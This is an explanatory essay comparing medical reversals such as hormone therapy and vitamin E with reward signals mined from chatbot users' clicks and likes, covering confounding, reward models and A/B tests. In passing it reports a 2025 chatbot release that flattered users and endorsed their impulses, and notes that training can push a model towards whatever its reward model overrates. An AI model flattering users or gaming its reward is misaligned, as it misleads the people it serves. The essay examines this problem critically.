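# What medical reversals teach about trusting reward signals mined from observational data

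## What is a medical reversal, and what is a reward mined from observational data?

A medical reversal happens when doctors adopt a practice and researchers later find, in a randomised trial, that it is no better than what doctors did before, or than doing less. Some of these practices had looked well supported because patients who received them fared better than patients who did not, but this was due to differences between the patients, not the treatment.

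Companies that build chatbots now face a similar problem. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gets part of its behaviour from training on numerical scores for its responses. Some developers derive those scores from which responses users click, copy, like or ignore. If users who saw a certain kind of response seemed happier, training makes that kind of response more common. Medical researchers have long made inferences of this form and have a record of which ones failed. We don't yet know how much of their experience applies to language models.

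### Observational data, randomised trials and confounding

Observational data record what people chose or were given in ordinary life, without random assignment. Suppose 100 people grow tomatoes on neighbouring allotments, and 50 of them use a certain plant food. The users harvest an average of 8.8 kilograms each and the others 5.2, so the plant food looks very effective.

Now suppose the plant food does nothing. Half of the 100 are keen gardeners who water and weed every day and harvest 10 kilograms each. The other half are casual and harvest 4 kilograms each. Forty of the keen gardeners bought the plant food, but only ten of the casual ones did. That difference is enough to produce the averages of 8.8 and 5.2. This is called confounding, and it happens when something (here, keenness) influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

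In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by luck. If the gardeners drew lots for the plant food, each group would contain about 25 keen and 25 casual gardeners, both groups would harvest about 7 kilograms per gardener, and the apparent benefit would disappear.

Another remedy, besides random assignment, is to compare keen gardeners with other keen gardeners and casual gardeners with other casual ones. In this example that would give the right answer, but only if somebody had recorded who was keen. Most disputes about observational evidence concern factors that nobody recorded, which analysts therefore can't adjust for.

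### What counts as a medical reversal

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines medical reversals as practices that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. To compile their list of 396, the reviewers excluded trials of novel treatments and kept those of established practices, meaning ones in regular use outside research. A trial counted against a practice if it missed its main goal, or if it measured an outcome like death or quality of life and did not show the practice to be superior. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to do better. The reviewers then looked for a systematic review of each practice and dropped the cases where that review contradicted the trial.

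The "no better" in the definition covers both practices that were useless and practices that did harm. Among people in cardiac arrest, 3.1% of those whom paramedics treated with an automatic chest-compression device left hospital with good brain function, against 7.5% of those given compressions by hand. The definition also includes cases that are less settled than the word "reversal" suggests. One entry on the list is yearly mammography for women in their forties, based on a trial with 160,921 participants. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83 in the screened group (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.04), which is compatible with anything from a one-third fall in such deaths to a slight rise. The trial therefore didn't rule out a benefit, even though it failed to demonstrate one.

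Doctors also abandon practices that work when better ones become available. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* calls this replacement and distinguishes it from reversal. Its example is tenecteplase, which proved superior to alteplase in treating a type of heart attack, though using alteplase had not been a mistake. Similarly, if developers drop a reward because they have found a better one, that is not evidence that the old one was misleading.

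Why doctors adopted a practice matters most for the comparison with language models. The relevant reversals are those where observational evidence supported the practice, and many reversals are not of this kind. Doctors recommended a cervical pessary, a silicone device, to pregnant women at risk of giving birth early, believing it took pressure off the cervix. In the trial, 12.0% of the women with a pessary had a spontaneous preterm birth, compared with 10.8% of those without one. Oncologists delivered chemotherapy straight into the artery of the liver, expecting more of the drug to reach the tumour. Median survival was 14.7 months, compared with 14.8 months with an ordinary drip. Both practices rested on reasoning about mechanism, so we can learn something about such reasoning from their failure, but very little about confounding.

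Coronary bypass surgery is closer to the case at issue. Surgeons can operate on a stopped heart, with a pump doing its work, or "off-pump", on a heart that is still beating. In the 1990s observational studies linked off-pump surgery with better early results, and it came back into favour. In a later trial with 2,203 patients, the risk of death within five years was 1.28 times as high after off-pump surgery as after surgery with the pump. A larger trial, with 4,752 patients, found practically no difference in a combined count of deaths, strokes, heart attacks, kidney failure and repeat procedures. Even here, observational evidence was not the only argument for off-pump surgery, since surgeons also worried that clamping the aorta for the pump might cause strokes. Observational evidence often comes with a plausible story, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them persuaded people.

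Herrera-Perez and colleagues remark that doctors adopt many testable practices based on nonrandomised data or biological plausibility. But they sorted their reversals by medical discipline, type of intervention and source of funding, not by the kind of evidence that had led to adoption, so the length of their list does not measure how often observational evidence misleads.

Acting before a trial can be reasonable. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a study of cancer journals, notes that patients with advanced cancer and few options may accept treatments that no randomised trial supports. If a later trial shows that the treatment works, those patients benefited from getting it early. If not, they bore its side effects and cost, and lost the chance to try something else.

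### How a reward model works, and where a mined reward comes from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step that uses rewards. Developers give the language model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate them according to a set of reward signals. They then adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

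People cannot do all this rating by hand. In one training run at Meta, engineers used on the order of 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or more than a million examples. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good a response is, and use its scores to train the language model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in two stages. Developers first fit the reward model to evidence of what people prefer, then train the language model to make its average reward as high as possible, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The second stage therefore also trains the language model toward any errors in the reward model.

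The traditional evidence for the first stage comes from paid annotators. An annotator reads a conversation with two candidate responses and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and developers adjust it so that the chosen response tends to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring the first, and the chance rises to about 88% when the first leads by 2 points. Because the same annotator sees both responses, a difference between cheerful and grumpy annotators cannot explain the choice.

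Other datasets have one rating per text, and their safeguard is random assignment, as Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. A crowdsourcing platform assigns texts to annotators at random instead of letting them choose, so the ratings form a randomised experiment.

A mined reward is learned from behaviour recorded in ordinary use, such as clicks or likes, rather than from judgements collected for the purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta, whose engineers also carried out the training run above. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, to a response, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns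 of conversation, the response, and a label of 1 if the response had received a heart or 0 if it had not. They oversampled the responses with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the data. A model trained on these examples estimates the probability that a response will get a heart, and that probability is the reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's role-playing chatbots, lists signals the team tried besides hearts, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

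Mined data are attractive for more than their low cost. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. This is a serious argument, and medicine has a version of it, since the volunteers in a trial are often unlike the patients in a clinic. Random assignment makes the comparison among annotators fair, but their priorities may still differ from those of users.

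A recorded reaction depends on much besides the quality of the response. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the log shows a copy only if the user liked the response and also had a reason to copy it. People copy a good factual answer into a document, but hardly anyone copies a line of friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it, so a missing copy doesn't mean the user disliked the response. Reactions also depend on layout. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which concerns a system that suggests the user's next question, reports that people clicked the first suggestion more often because of its position.

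Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, call annotators' feedback "experimental" and users' feedback "observational", which is the line medicine draws between trials and records.

### The shared problem in symbols

Let X be the treatment or response a person received, and Y the outcome, expressed as a number. E[Y|X] is the average outcome among people who happened to receive X. Anyone with the records can compute it.

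A decision instead requires E[Y(x)], the average outcome if everyone were given x. Here Y(x) is the outcome a person would have if given x, whether or not they actually got it. We can't calculate this average directly from the records, because for most people Y(x) never happened.

In the allotments, E[Y|X] for the plant food is 8.8 kilograms, while E[Y(x)] is 7. The size of the error follows from a little algebra. If a share p of people got x, then

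E[Y|X = x] − E[Y(x)] = (1 − p) × (E[Y(x)|X = x] − E[Y(x)|X ≠ x]).

The bracket on the right compares how people who got x and people who could have got x but did not would fare if they all got it. If every gardener used plant food, those who bought it would harvest 8.8 kilograms and the rest 5.2, a difference of 3.6. Half of the gardeners went without, so the error is half of that difference, or 1.8 kilograms. Random assignment makes the bracket zero, apart from chance differences, because keen gardeners are no more likely than others to be assigned plant food. E[Y|X] then equals E[Y(x)], so we can use the records to estimate what would happen if everyone got x.

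Lin and colleagues, who propose a training method based on this distinction, illustrate the error with hate speech. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them well. On a site where readers choose what to read, hateful posts can get good average ratings, E[Y|X], even though the average if all readers rated them, E[Y(x)], would be poor. Developers who trained a model on these ratings to rid it of hate speech would partly teach it to produce hate speech.

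### The correspondence with medicine

The A/B test is the counterpart of the clinical trial. It randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, trace both to the same family of experimental methods from the early twentieth century. Nie and colleagues typically gave a new chatbot to 10% of traffic, kept the old one for another 10%, and compared the two groups over a week. Kohavi and colleagues report that about two thirds of the promising ideas tested in experiments at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve their target measure.

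With that, the parts of the comparison line up as follows.

| Medicine | Language models |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Response |
| Patient | User |
| Health outcome | Benefit to the user |
| Marker, such as blood pressure | Recorded reaction, such as a heart |
| Randomised trial | A/B test |
| Adoption by doctors | Training on the reward |

This hypothesis still needs to be tested. It is useful only if the early features that distinguished treatments later reversed also distinguish rewards that later misled developers. There are also reasons to doubt that either half of the table is as neat as it looks.

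In the first row, patients and doctors choose treatments, often for reasons that are never recorded. With a chatbot, the program rather than the user produces the response, generating it from the conversation so far with some randomness. If two users had exactly the same conversation with the same model, any difference between the responses they got would be due to chance, much like treatment assignment in a randomized trial. In that respect, chat logs may be better evidence than medical records. But hardly any two conversations are the same, so a reward model has to compare responses across different conversations and different people, which reintroduces confounding. Confounding also returns if the reward model is given less of the conversation than the chatbot was.

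Medical trials and A/B tests also differ in how long they run and what they measure. Kohavi and colleagues name the time horizon as a major difference: A/B tests usually run for a week or two, and many medical trials need far longer. Trials can count deaths, whereas A/B tests mostly count the same sort of reactions that went into the mined reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot that was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The A/B tests before the release had looked good because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users had been properly assigned at random, but the tests did not measure sycophancy.

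The last row may be the weakest. Doctors who adopt a drug prescribe the same drug that earlier patients took, but training on a reward changes the responses themselves and can push the language model towards ones that no user in the data saw. The data provide no E[Y|X] for those responses, so their rewards are only the reward model's extrapolation.

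## Which treatments looked good in observational data and failed in trials?

Hormone therapy after menopause is probably the best-known treatment that looked good in observational studies and then failed in a trial. Doctors prescribe estrogen because it relieves hot flashes and night sweats. Women who still have a uterus also take a second hormone, progestin, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. In the 1980s several studies suggested that hormones also protected the heart. US prescriptions grew from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, and *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* links this growth partly to the newly suggested benefits.

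### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The most influential of these was a cohort study of American nurses, in which researchers recorded what the women took and then tracked who fell ill. In *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Stampfer, Colditz and colleagues (1991) reported on 48,470 nurses who were past menopause and had no history of heart disease or cancer. During up to ten years of follow-up, heart attacks and coronary deaths were 44% less common among those taking estrogen than among those who had never taken it, after adjustment for age and other risk factors (relative risk 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80).

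The researchers knew about confounding. Women on hormones might have seen their doctors more often, so the team repeated the analysis among women who had all seen a doctor recently, and found a relative risk of 0.45. When they left out smokers, the heaviest women and anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, it was 0.53. The apparent benefit survived both of these sensible checks. The Los Angeles Times, in *Estrogen Found to Reduce Risk of Heart Disease*, described the results as the most reliable evidence to date. Some researchers disagreed, notably those of the Framingham Study, who had reported in 1985 that estrogen seemed to increase coronary risk. But most cohorts agreed with the nurses' study, and a 1998 meta-analysis of them put the relative risk at 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for estrogen with progestin.

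HERS, the first randomised trial of the combination for preventing coronary events, enrolled 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. *Postmenopausal Hormone Use and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Events*, by Grodstein, Manson and Stampfer, summarises the result as no overall effect, with unexpectedly more events in the first year and fewer in the final years. One could still argue that hormones prevent heart disease in healthy women, even if they come too late for women who already have it.

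The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested that idea by randomly assigning 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators had planned to continue for 8.5 years, but the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the overall harms seemed to exceed the benefits. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) for coronary disease, meaning the rate was about 29% higher in the hormone group. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Those risks are small for any one woman, but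 hormone use was very common: just before the trial reported, two in five American women past menopause, or more, were taking hormones.

Comparing the nurses' 0.56 with the trial's 1.29, as people usually do, exaggerates the contradiction, because the nurses' figure is for estrogen and the trial gave estrogen with progestin. A second WHI trial compared estrogen alone with placebo in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes* (Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues, 2013) reports a hazard ratio of 0.94 (0.78 to 1.14) for coronary disease in that trial. It also uses more complete records from the first trial, which lowered the 1.29 to 1.18 (0.95 to 1.45), a range that includes no effect. So neither treatment detectably prevented heart disease in the trials, and the evidence that the combination causes it is weaker than the 2002 headline suggested. The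 clearest sign of harm was in the first year on the combination, when the hazard ratio was 1.80 (1.08 to 2.99).

### Why the cohorts and the trials disagreed

That first year explains a good part of the gap. Trials follow everyone from the start of treatment, so investigators count the early heart attacks. The cohort studies mostly began with women who were already taking hormones. *Point*, a commentary on how epidemiologists define exposure, explains that most of these women had by then got through the period of raised risk.

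Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. Over five years each group has 20 heart attacks, so the hormones make no difference overall. The women taking hormones have 8 heart attacks in the first year and 3 in each of the next four, while the others have 4 every year. Researchers who enrol both groups at the end of the first year will count 12 heart attacks among the users and 16 among the others, and report that hormones cut the risk by about a quarter.

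The two groups of women are alike at the outset, unlike the gardeners in the allotment example, where the keen ones bought the plant food. The comparison goes wrong because follow-up starts late, so adjusting for smoking or blood pressure wouldn't fix it. Records of a chatbot's regular users could similarly be missing people who disliked it in the first week and left.

*Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* compares 53,054 women from the WHI's observational study with the 16,608 in its trial. When the analysts sorted the women by how long they had been taking hormones, the observational findings on coronary disease agreed with the trial's. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study using the trial's design, including its rule of comparing women by the treatment they started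 on, whether or not they kept taking it. The original cohort analyses matched no trial that anyone could run, because nobody can randomly assign a woman to have already been taking hormones for several years. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* lists this fault as a common explanation for the discrepancy.

These reanalyses are reassuring about observational data, but less than they first appear, because the analysts already knew the trial's result. That made it easier to see which of a study's many design choices mattered, and it's hard to know whether anyone would have made the right ones in 1991. Late follow-up may not be the whole explanation either, because women who choose hormones may be healthier than those who don't (healthy-user bias).

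### A reversal partly revised

The women in the WHI trials were 63 on average, while American women reach menopause at about 51. This led to a second explanation for the gap: hormones help the heart if a woman starts soon after menopause and harm it if she starts late. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* puts the dividing line at about age 60, or ten years after menopause, and argues that the trials and the cohorts agree for younger women.

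The WHI data only partly support this. With estrogen alone, younger women had better results than older ones for heart attacks, deaths and an overall index of serious events. With the combination, the hazard ratios for coronary disease were similar at all ages. They showed a hint of a trend with time since menopause, but the risk was clearly raised only in women more than 20 years past it. Manson and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they ask readers to treat the p-values with caution.

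In absolute terms, the combination led to 12 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year among women in their fifties and 38 among women in their seventies. Estrogen alone led to 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older one. Part of the difference between age groups is unrelated to timing, because older women have more heart attacks and strokes anyway, so the same proportional increase produces more extra cases.

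In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that the trials had been a poor guide for younger women with menopausal symptoms. It asked manufacturers to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Labels for hormones that act on the whole body will still include information about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer outside the box, and estrogen-alone versions of these hormones will keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Only the dementia warning will be removed entirely. The new labels also suggest considering treatment for hot flashes before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

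The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026. It approved revised labels for three estrogen patches on October 30, as EconoTimes reported in *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). By then 29 companies had proposed changes, which the agency was still reviewing. The FDA did not convene an advisory committee. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that such broad changes could make potential harms less visible. The Medical Letter, a bulletin on prescription drugs, expects more younger women to take hormones as a result and would like long-term safety data on them.

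The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, went well beyond the labels in its press release on the change. It claimed that women who start early may reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease "by as much as 50%", which is about the size of the old cohort estimates. Neither WHI trial showed such a reduction across its participants, and Manson and colleagues concluded that the trials do not support using hormones to prevent chronic disease. HHS also described the increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant. That was arguable in 2002, when the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.59, but over 13 years of follow-up the increase for the combination was statistically significant, with a hazard ratio of 1.28 (1.11 to 1.48).

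Medical opinion has changed on using hormone therapy to treat menopause symptoms. In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued new guidance stressing this use, as ABC News reported in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026). Manson, who led the 2013 analysis, told reporters that hormone therapy should be the first treatment for moderate to severe symptoms, though it doesn't suit everyone. A woman of 51 with bad hot flashes now gets different advice than she would have in 2003, but the advice for a healthy woman of 65 who wants to prevent a heart attack hasn't changed.

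### Beta carotene and lung cancer

Many epidemiological and laboratory studies suggested that beta carotene, the orange pigment in carrots that the body turns into vitamin A, protected against cancer. An influential 1981 review drew them together. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) uses that review as its example of the claim, so, unlike for hormones, there is no single cohort estimate to compare with the trials.

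Two of three trials found more lung cancer among people given beta carotene. In Finland, the ATBC trial enrolled 29,133 male smokers, and those who took beta carotene had 1.18 times the lung cancer risk of those who did not (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.36). CARET, an American trial of 18,314 people at high risk from smoking or asbestos, combined beta carotene with retinol, a form of vitamin A, and found a relative risk of 1.28 (1.04 to 1.57). A third trial, among American doctors, few of whom smoked, found practically no difference in the risk of cancer of any kind (relative risk 0.98, 0.91 to 1.06).

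The usual explanation has two parts. First, people who eat a lot of beta carotene eat a lot of vegetables, and they tend to smoke less and live differently in other ways, so confounding explains some of their advantage. Second, the trials used capsules of purified beta carotene, in doses far above what a normal diet provides, which people in the earlier studies had mostly not taken. Even a perfect analysis of vegetable eaters would have been little help in predicting the capsules' effects. It is less certain why the capsules harmed smokers rather than having no effect.

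Training on a mined reward can go far beyond anything in the records, as the capsules did. If users like a little encouragement, the trained model may encourage them in every sentence.

### Vitamin E and heart disease

Vitamin E also had a plausible mechanism, since it is an antioxidant and laboratory work suggested that antioxidants might slow damage to the arteries. In 1993, two cohort studies reported that people who had taken it for two years had less cardiovascular disease than people who took none. The relative risk was 0.63 (0.47 to 0.84) among men and 0.59 (0.38 to 0.91) among women. One study included 39,910 men and the other 87,245 women (Ioannidis 2005, *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*).

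Two large studies of vitamin E, one of male health professionals and one of nurses, reached nearly the same answer, but this replication doesn't rule out a shared error. Participants in both studies decided for themselves whether to take vitamins. If people who take vitamin E are healthier to begin with, the second study will repeat the first one's error, and a larger sample will only measure that error more precisely.

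CHAOS, a randomised trial published in 1996, then appeared to confirm that vitamin E worked. It gave vitamin E or a placebo to 2,002 heart patients and found 47% fewer cardiovascular events in the vitamin E group, but no benefit for deaths. HOPE, a trial with more than 9,000 patients, followed in 2000. Its relative risk was 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16), which rules out a reduction of more than about 5%, where the cohorts had suggested around 40%. Other trials also found no benefit, so CHAOS is a warning against treating any single trial as the truth. A 2004 meta-analysis reported that high doses slightly increased the risk of death (1.04, interval 1.01 to 1.07).

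Later work partly restored the case for hormones, but nothing similar has happened for vitamin E. The most widely accepted explanation for why vitamin E looked good in observational data is that the people who took vitamins were already healthier.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

The most recent case is semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes and weight loss that mimics GLP-1, a hormone involved in releasing insulin. Studies of patient records had linked drugs of this class with less dementia among people with diabetes or obesity. By then, researchers had learned from the earlier hormone case. One of the studies listed in NeurologyLive's (2025) coverage of the trials used nationwide US records and target trial emulation, in which analysts first write the protocol of a randomised trial and then follow it as closely as the records allow. Animal research and earlier clinical studies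 had also suggested a benefit.

Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, paid for two trials of the drug, evoke and evoke+, in 3,808 people aged 55 to 85 with early Alzheimer's disease at 566 sites in 40 countries. The main measure was a rating of memory and everyday functioning on which a higher score is worse, and participants started at 3.7 on average. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports that after two years, scores in evoke had risen by 2.3 points on both semaglutide and placebo. In evoke+, they had risen by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. The confidence intervals exclude a benefit of more than about a third of a point in either trial. When the company announced the results in November 2025, it said that the drug had improved biological markers of the disease without delaying its progression, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Novo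 Nordisk announces topline results from the Evoke and Evoke+ trials* (2025).

The patient records and the trials addressed different questions, so the trial results don't show that the records were misleading. The records covered whether people with diabetes or obesity later developed dementia, while the trials measured how fast Alzheimer's disease progressed in people who already had it. A drug could delay the start of a disease and be useless once it is under way. The hormone trials had the same ambiguity after HERS, until the WHI removed it by enrolling healthy women. An equivalent trial of semaglutide would have to follow people without dementia for long enough to see who develops it, which would be slow and expensive. Until someone does this, either confounding or the difference between the questions could explain the conflicting results.

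Semaglutide for Alzheimer's disease is also not a medical reversal, because it had not become established practice. I think it is better for an observational finding to fail before the treatment becomes established.

The company took the signal as a reason to run a trial. The result was clear, and the harm was limited to a few thousand volunteers. Millions of women were already taking hormones by the time anyone ran the trial for that treatment.

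### How long refuted claims survive

Even a clear trial doesn't end the argument. To see what happens to a famous observational claim after large trials contradict it, Tatsioni and colleagues collected articles that cited the two 1993 vitamin E studies. They sampled articles from 1997, when the claim was at its strongest; 2001, just after the HOPE trial; and 2005. Two readers independently rated each article as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided.

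| Year of citing article | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Half of the articles from 2005, five years after HOPE, still treated the benefit as real. Of the 60 favourable articles from 2001 and 2005, only 10 cited HOPE, compared with 34 of the 52 others. Favourable articles were much more common in specialist journals than in general medical ones.

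Tatsioni and colleagues found the same pattern for two other claims in articles published in 2006. Ten of the 16 articles citing the beta carotene review were favourable, a decade after the trials, and nine of those ten mentioned none of the trials that contradicted it. The other claim, that estrogen prevents dementia, rested largely on a 1996 observational study in which women taking estrogen had 60% less dementia (confidence interval 15% to 78%). A WHI trial published in 2004 found a relative risk of 1.49, but the confidence interval (0.83 to 2.66) did not exclude a modest benefit. In 2006, 29 of the 47 articles citing the 1996 study were still favourable. The claim was still being made in 2025, when the HHS release also promised a 35% reduction in Alzheimer's disease.

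These percentages probably overstate how many scientists still believed the claims. People who cite an old study are more likely than others to agree with it, and fewer people were citing these studies. By 2006 the vitamin E studies were getting 20% of the citations they had received in 1997, while the average for articles of the same age in the same journal was 55%. Only 6 of the 29 articles that cited HOPE in 2005 were favourable. Guidelines no longer recommended any of the three treatments for these purposes.

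The defenders who did discuss the trials raised many objections. For vitamin E, they argued that the trials had used the synthetic form, the wrong dose, or patients whose disease was too advanced, or that people should have taken the pills with a fatty meal. For estrogen, they argued that the women were too old and the hormones were the wrong kind. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these objections may be valid, but point out that people defending a belief at all costs would produce a similar list.

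The FDA later found the objection about age persuasive, so it would be a mistake to dismiss such arguments just because they came after the trial. People could check this one because the two WHI trials included 8,833 women in their fifties, whose results supported it much better for estrogen alone than for the combination. A developer who says that a reward failed its A/B test only because the test included the wrong users could do the same check on the right ones.

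### The cases side by side

Except in the last row, the figures are relative risks or hazard ratios, so a number below 1 means that people who received the treatment did better.

| Treatment and outcome | Observational estimate | Trial estimate | Suspected cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen alone, coronary disease | 0.56 (nurses); 0.70 (pooled studies) | 0.94 | Follow-up began with continuing users; healthier users; possibly age at starting |
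| Estrogen plus progestin, coronary disease | 0.66 (pooled studies) | 1.18 (first reported as 1.29) | Follow-up began with continuing users; healthier users |
| Estrogen, dementia | 0.40 | 1.49, very uncertain | Disputed: selection of users, or the older age of women in the trial |
| Beta carotene, lung cancer | Lower risk, no single figure | 1.18 and 1.28 | Diet and smoking habits; capsules unlike food |
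| Vitamin E, cardiovascular disease | 0.63 (men); 0.59 (women) | 1.05 | Healthier users |
| Semaglutide, Alzheimer's disease | Less dementia among people with diabetes or obesity | No slowing of decline | Unresolved: confounding, or prevention compared with treatment |

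## How often do trials overturn observational findings, and which features predict it?

The observational findings on hormones and vitamin E are famous because trials overturned them, so we can't use them to estimate how often such findings fail in general. That estimate requires a collection of findings chosen by some rule other than whether they failed. Several teams have built such collections, and their results range from every claim failing to practically no average difference between observational studies and trials. Much of this disagreement comes from how the teams chose their cases and what they counted as a failure.

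### Counting failures

Ioannidis took the 49 studies of treatments published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. He then looked for later research that was larger or better controlled. He classed the original claim as contradicted if the later research showed the treatment to be ineffective. He classed the original effect as too strong if the later research showed a reduction in risk at most half as large, or a benefit that was brief or applied to few patients. Five of the six non-randomised studies fell into one of these two classes, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials (23%).

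That contrast is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but six studies is a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. They are also an unusual mix. Three are the hormone and vitamin E cohorts from the previous section, and a fourth linked flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, with less heart disease among 805 elderly people. The other two are case series of 9 and 22 patients, which are much weaker evidence than a cohort.

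Ioannidis found little sign that famous findings fail more often because they attract more attempts to refute them. Among less-cited articles matched for journal, year and design, 10 of the 38 with a positive finding failed in the same sense, compared with 14 of the 45 famous ones.

The statisticians Young and Karr found an even worse record in 2011. They reviewed 12 articles reporting trials of 52 observational claims, and none of the claims held up. But the articles averaged more than four claims each, and claims tested in the same trial share its participants and treatment, so these were far fewer than 52 independent tests.

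Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. This is not an error rate, because the total includes 1,373 trials of novel treatments, which could not count as reversals. Without those trials, the share is 24%.

Neither percentage measures how often observational research is wrong, since many of the practices never had observational support. Researchers also choose what to test, which can make the failure rate too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observational findings are wrong, and researchers run trials on the 60 that look most doubtful. If 30 of those fail, the failure rate is 50%, although only 10% of all the findings are wrong. The failure rate can also be too low, since nobody runs a trial of a practice that everyone is sure about, and some of those practices will be useless.

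### A disputed estimate for mortality

A fairer approach is to start with observational studies published before any trial on the same question, and then see what the trials found. *Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data* (Hemkens et al., 2016) did this for 16 questions about whether a treatment reduces deaths. All 16 observational studies used routine records, such as insurance claims, and adjusted for differences between patients. For five questions, the observational study and the trials estimated effects in opposite directions. Overall, the observational studies gave mortality estimates 31% more favourable than the trials (ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65).

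The 31% depends on the direction in which Hemkens and colleagues framed each comparison. Some of the studies compared two active treatments, so it was arbitrary whether to report A against B or B against A. The team reversed the comparison where necessary so that the observational study always favoured the treatment. Franklin, Dejene and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Bias in the Evaluation of Bias* that this rule produces an apparent exaggeration even when the observational studies are unbiased.

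Suppose two treatments are equally good, so the true odds ratio is 1, and the trial finds exactly that. By chance, the observational study reports either 0.8 or 1.25. If it reports 0.8, the trial's result divided by the observational one is 1.25. If it reports 1.25, the rule swaps the treatments, which turns the 1.25 into 0.8, and the ratio is again 1.25. The observational study seems to exaggerate the effect every time, although its errors are equally likely to favour either treatment.

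When Franklin and colleagues set the direction of each question by the trial's result instead, the pooled ratio fell from 1.31 to 0.98 (0.78 to 1.23). By choosing the directions freely, they could get any ratio from 0.68 to 1.47. They also applied the original rule to trials alone, comparing the first trial on each question with the later ones, and got 1.46 (0.97 to 2.18). By that standard, randomised trials exaggerate effects at least as much as observational studies do. In August 2018 the BMJ, which had published the original paper, issued a correction and a commentary on the dispute, Sterne's *Does the selective inversion approach demonstrate bias in the results of studies*.

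The 1.31 reflects a real effect of picking the treatment that looked better, although Franklin and colleagues are right that it is not evidence of confounding. The treatment that looked better has often had some luck, so doctors who adopt it should expect later results to be less impressive. Developers who train a language model towards the responses with the highest estimated reward should likewise expect those responses to be less good than estimated.

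The individual comparisons for the 16 questions are too imprecise to show much either way. Even the most precise had a confidence interval of 0.88 to 2.43, which is consistent with both close agreement and a very large exaggeration.

### Why agreement on average is not enough

Larger collections mostly find that observational studies and trials agree on average. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, searched the literature up to October 2025 and found 106 pairs of a trial and an observational analysis designed to copy it. The ratio of the observational estimate to the trial's averaged 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), where 1 means perfect agreement. They also cite an earlier Cochrane systematic review by Anglemyer and colleagues, which put the average at 1.08 (0.96 to 1.22).

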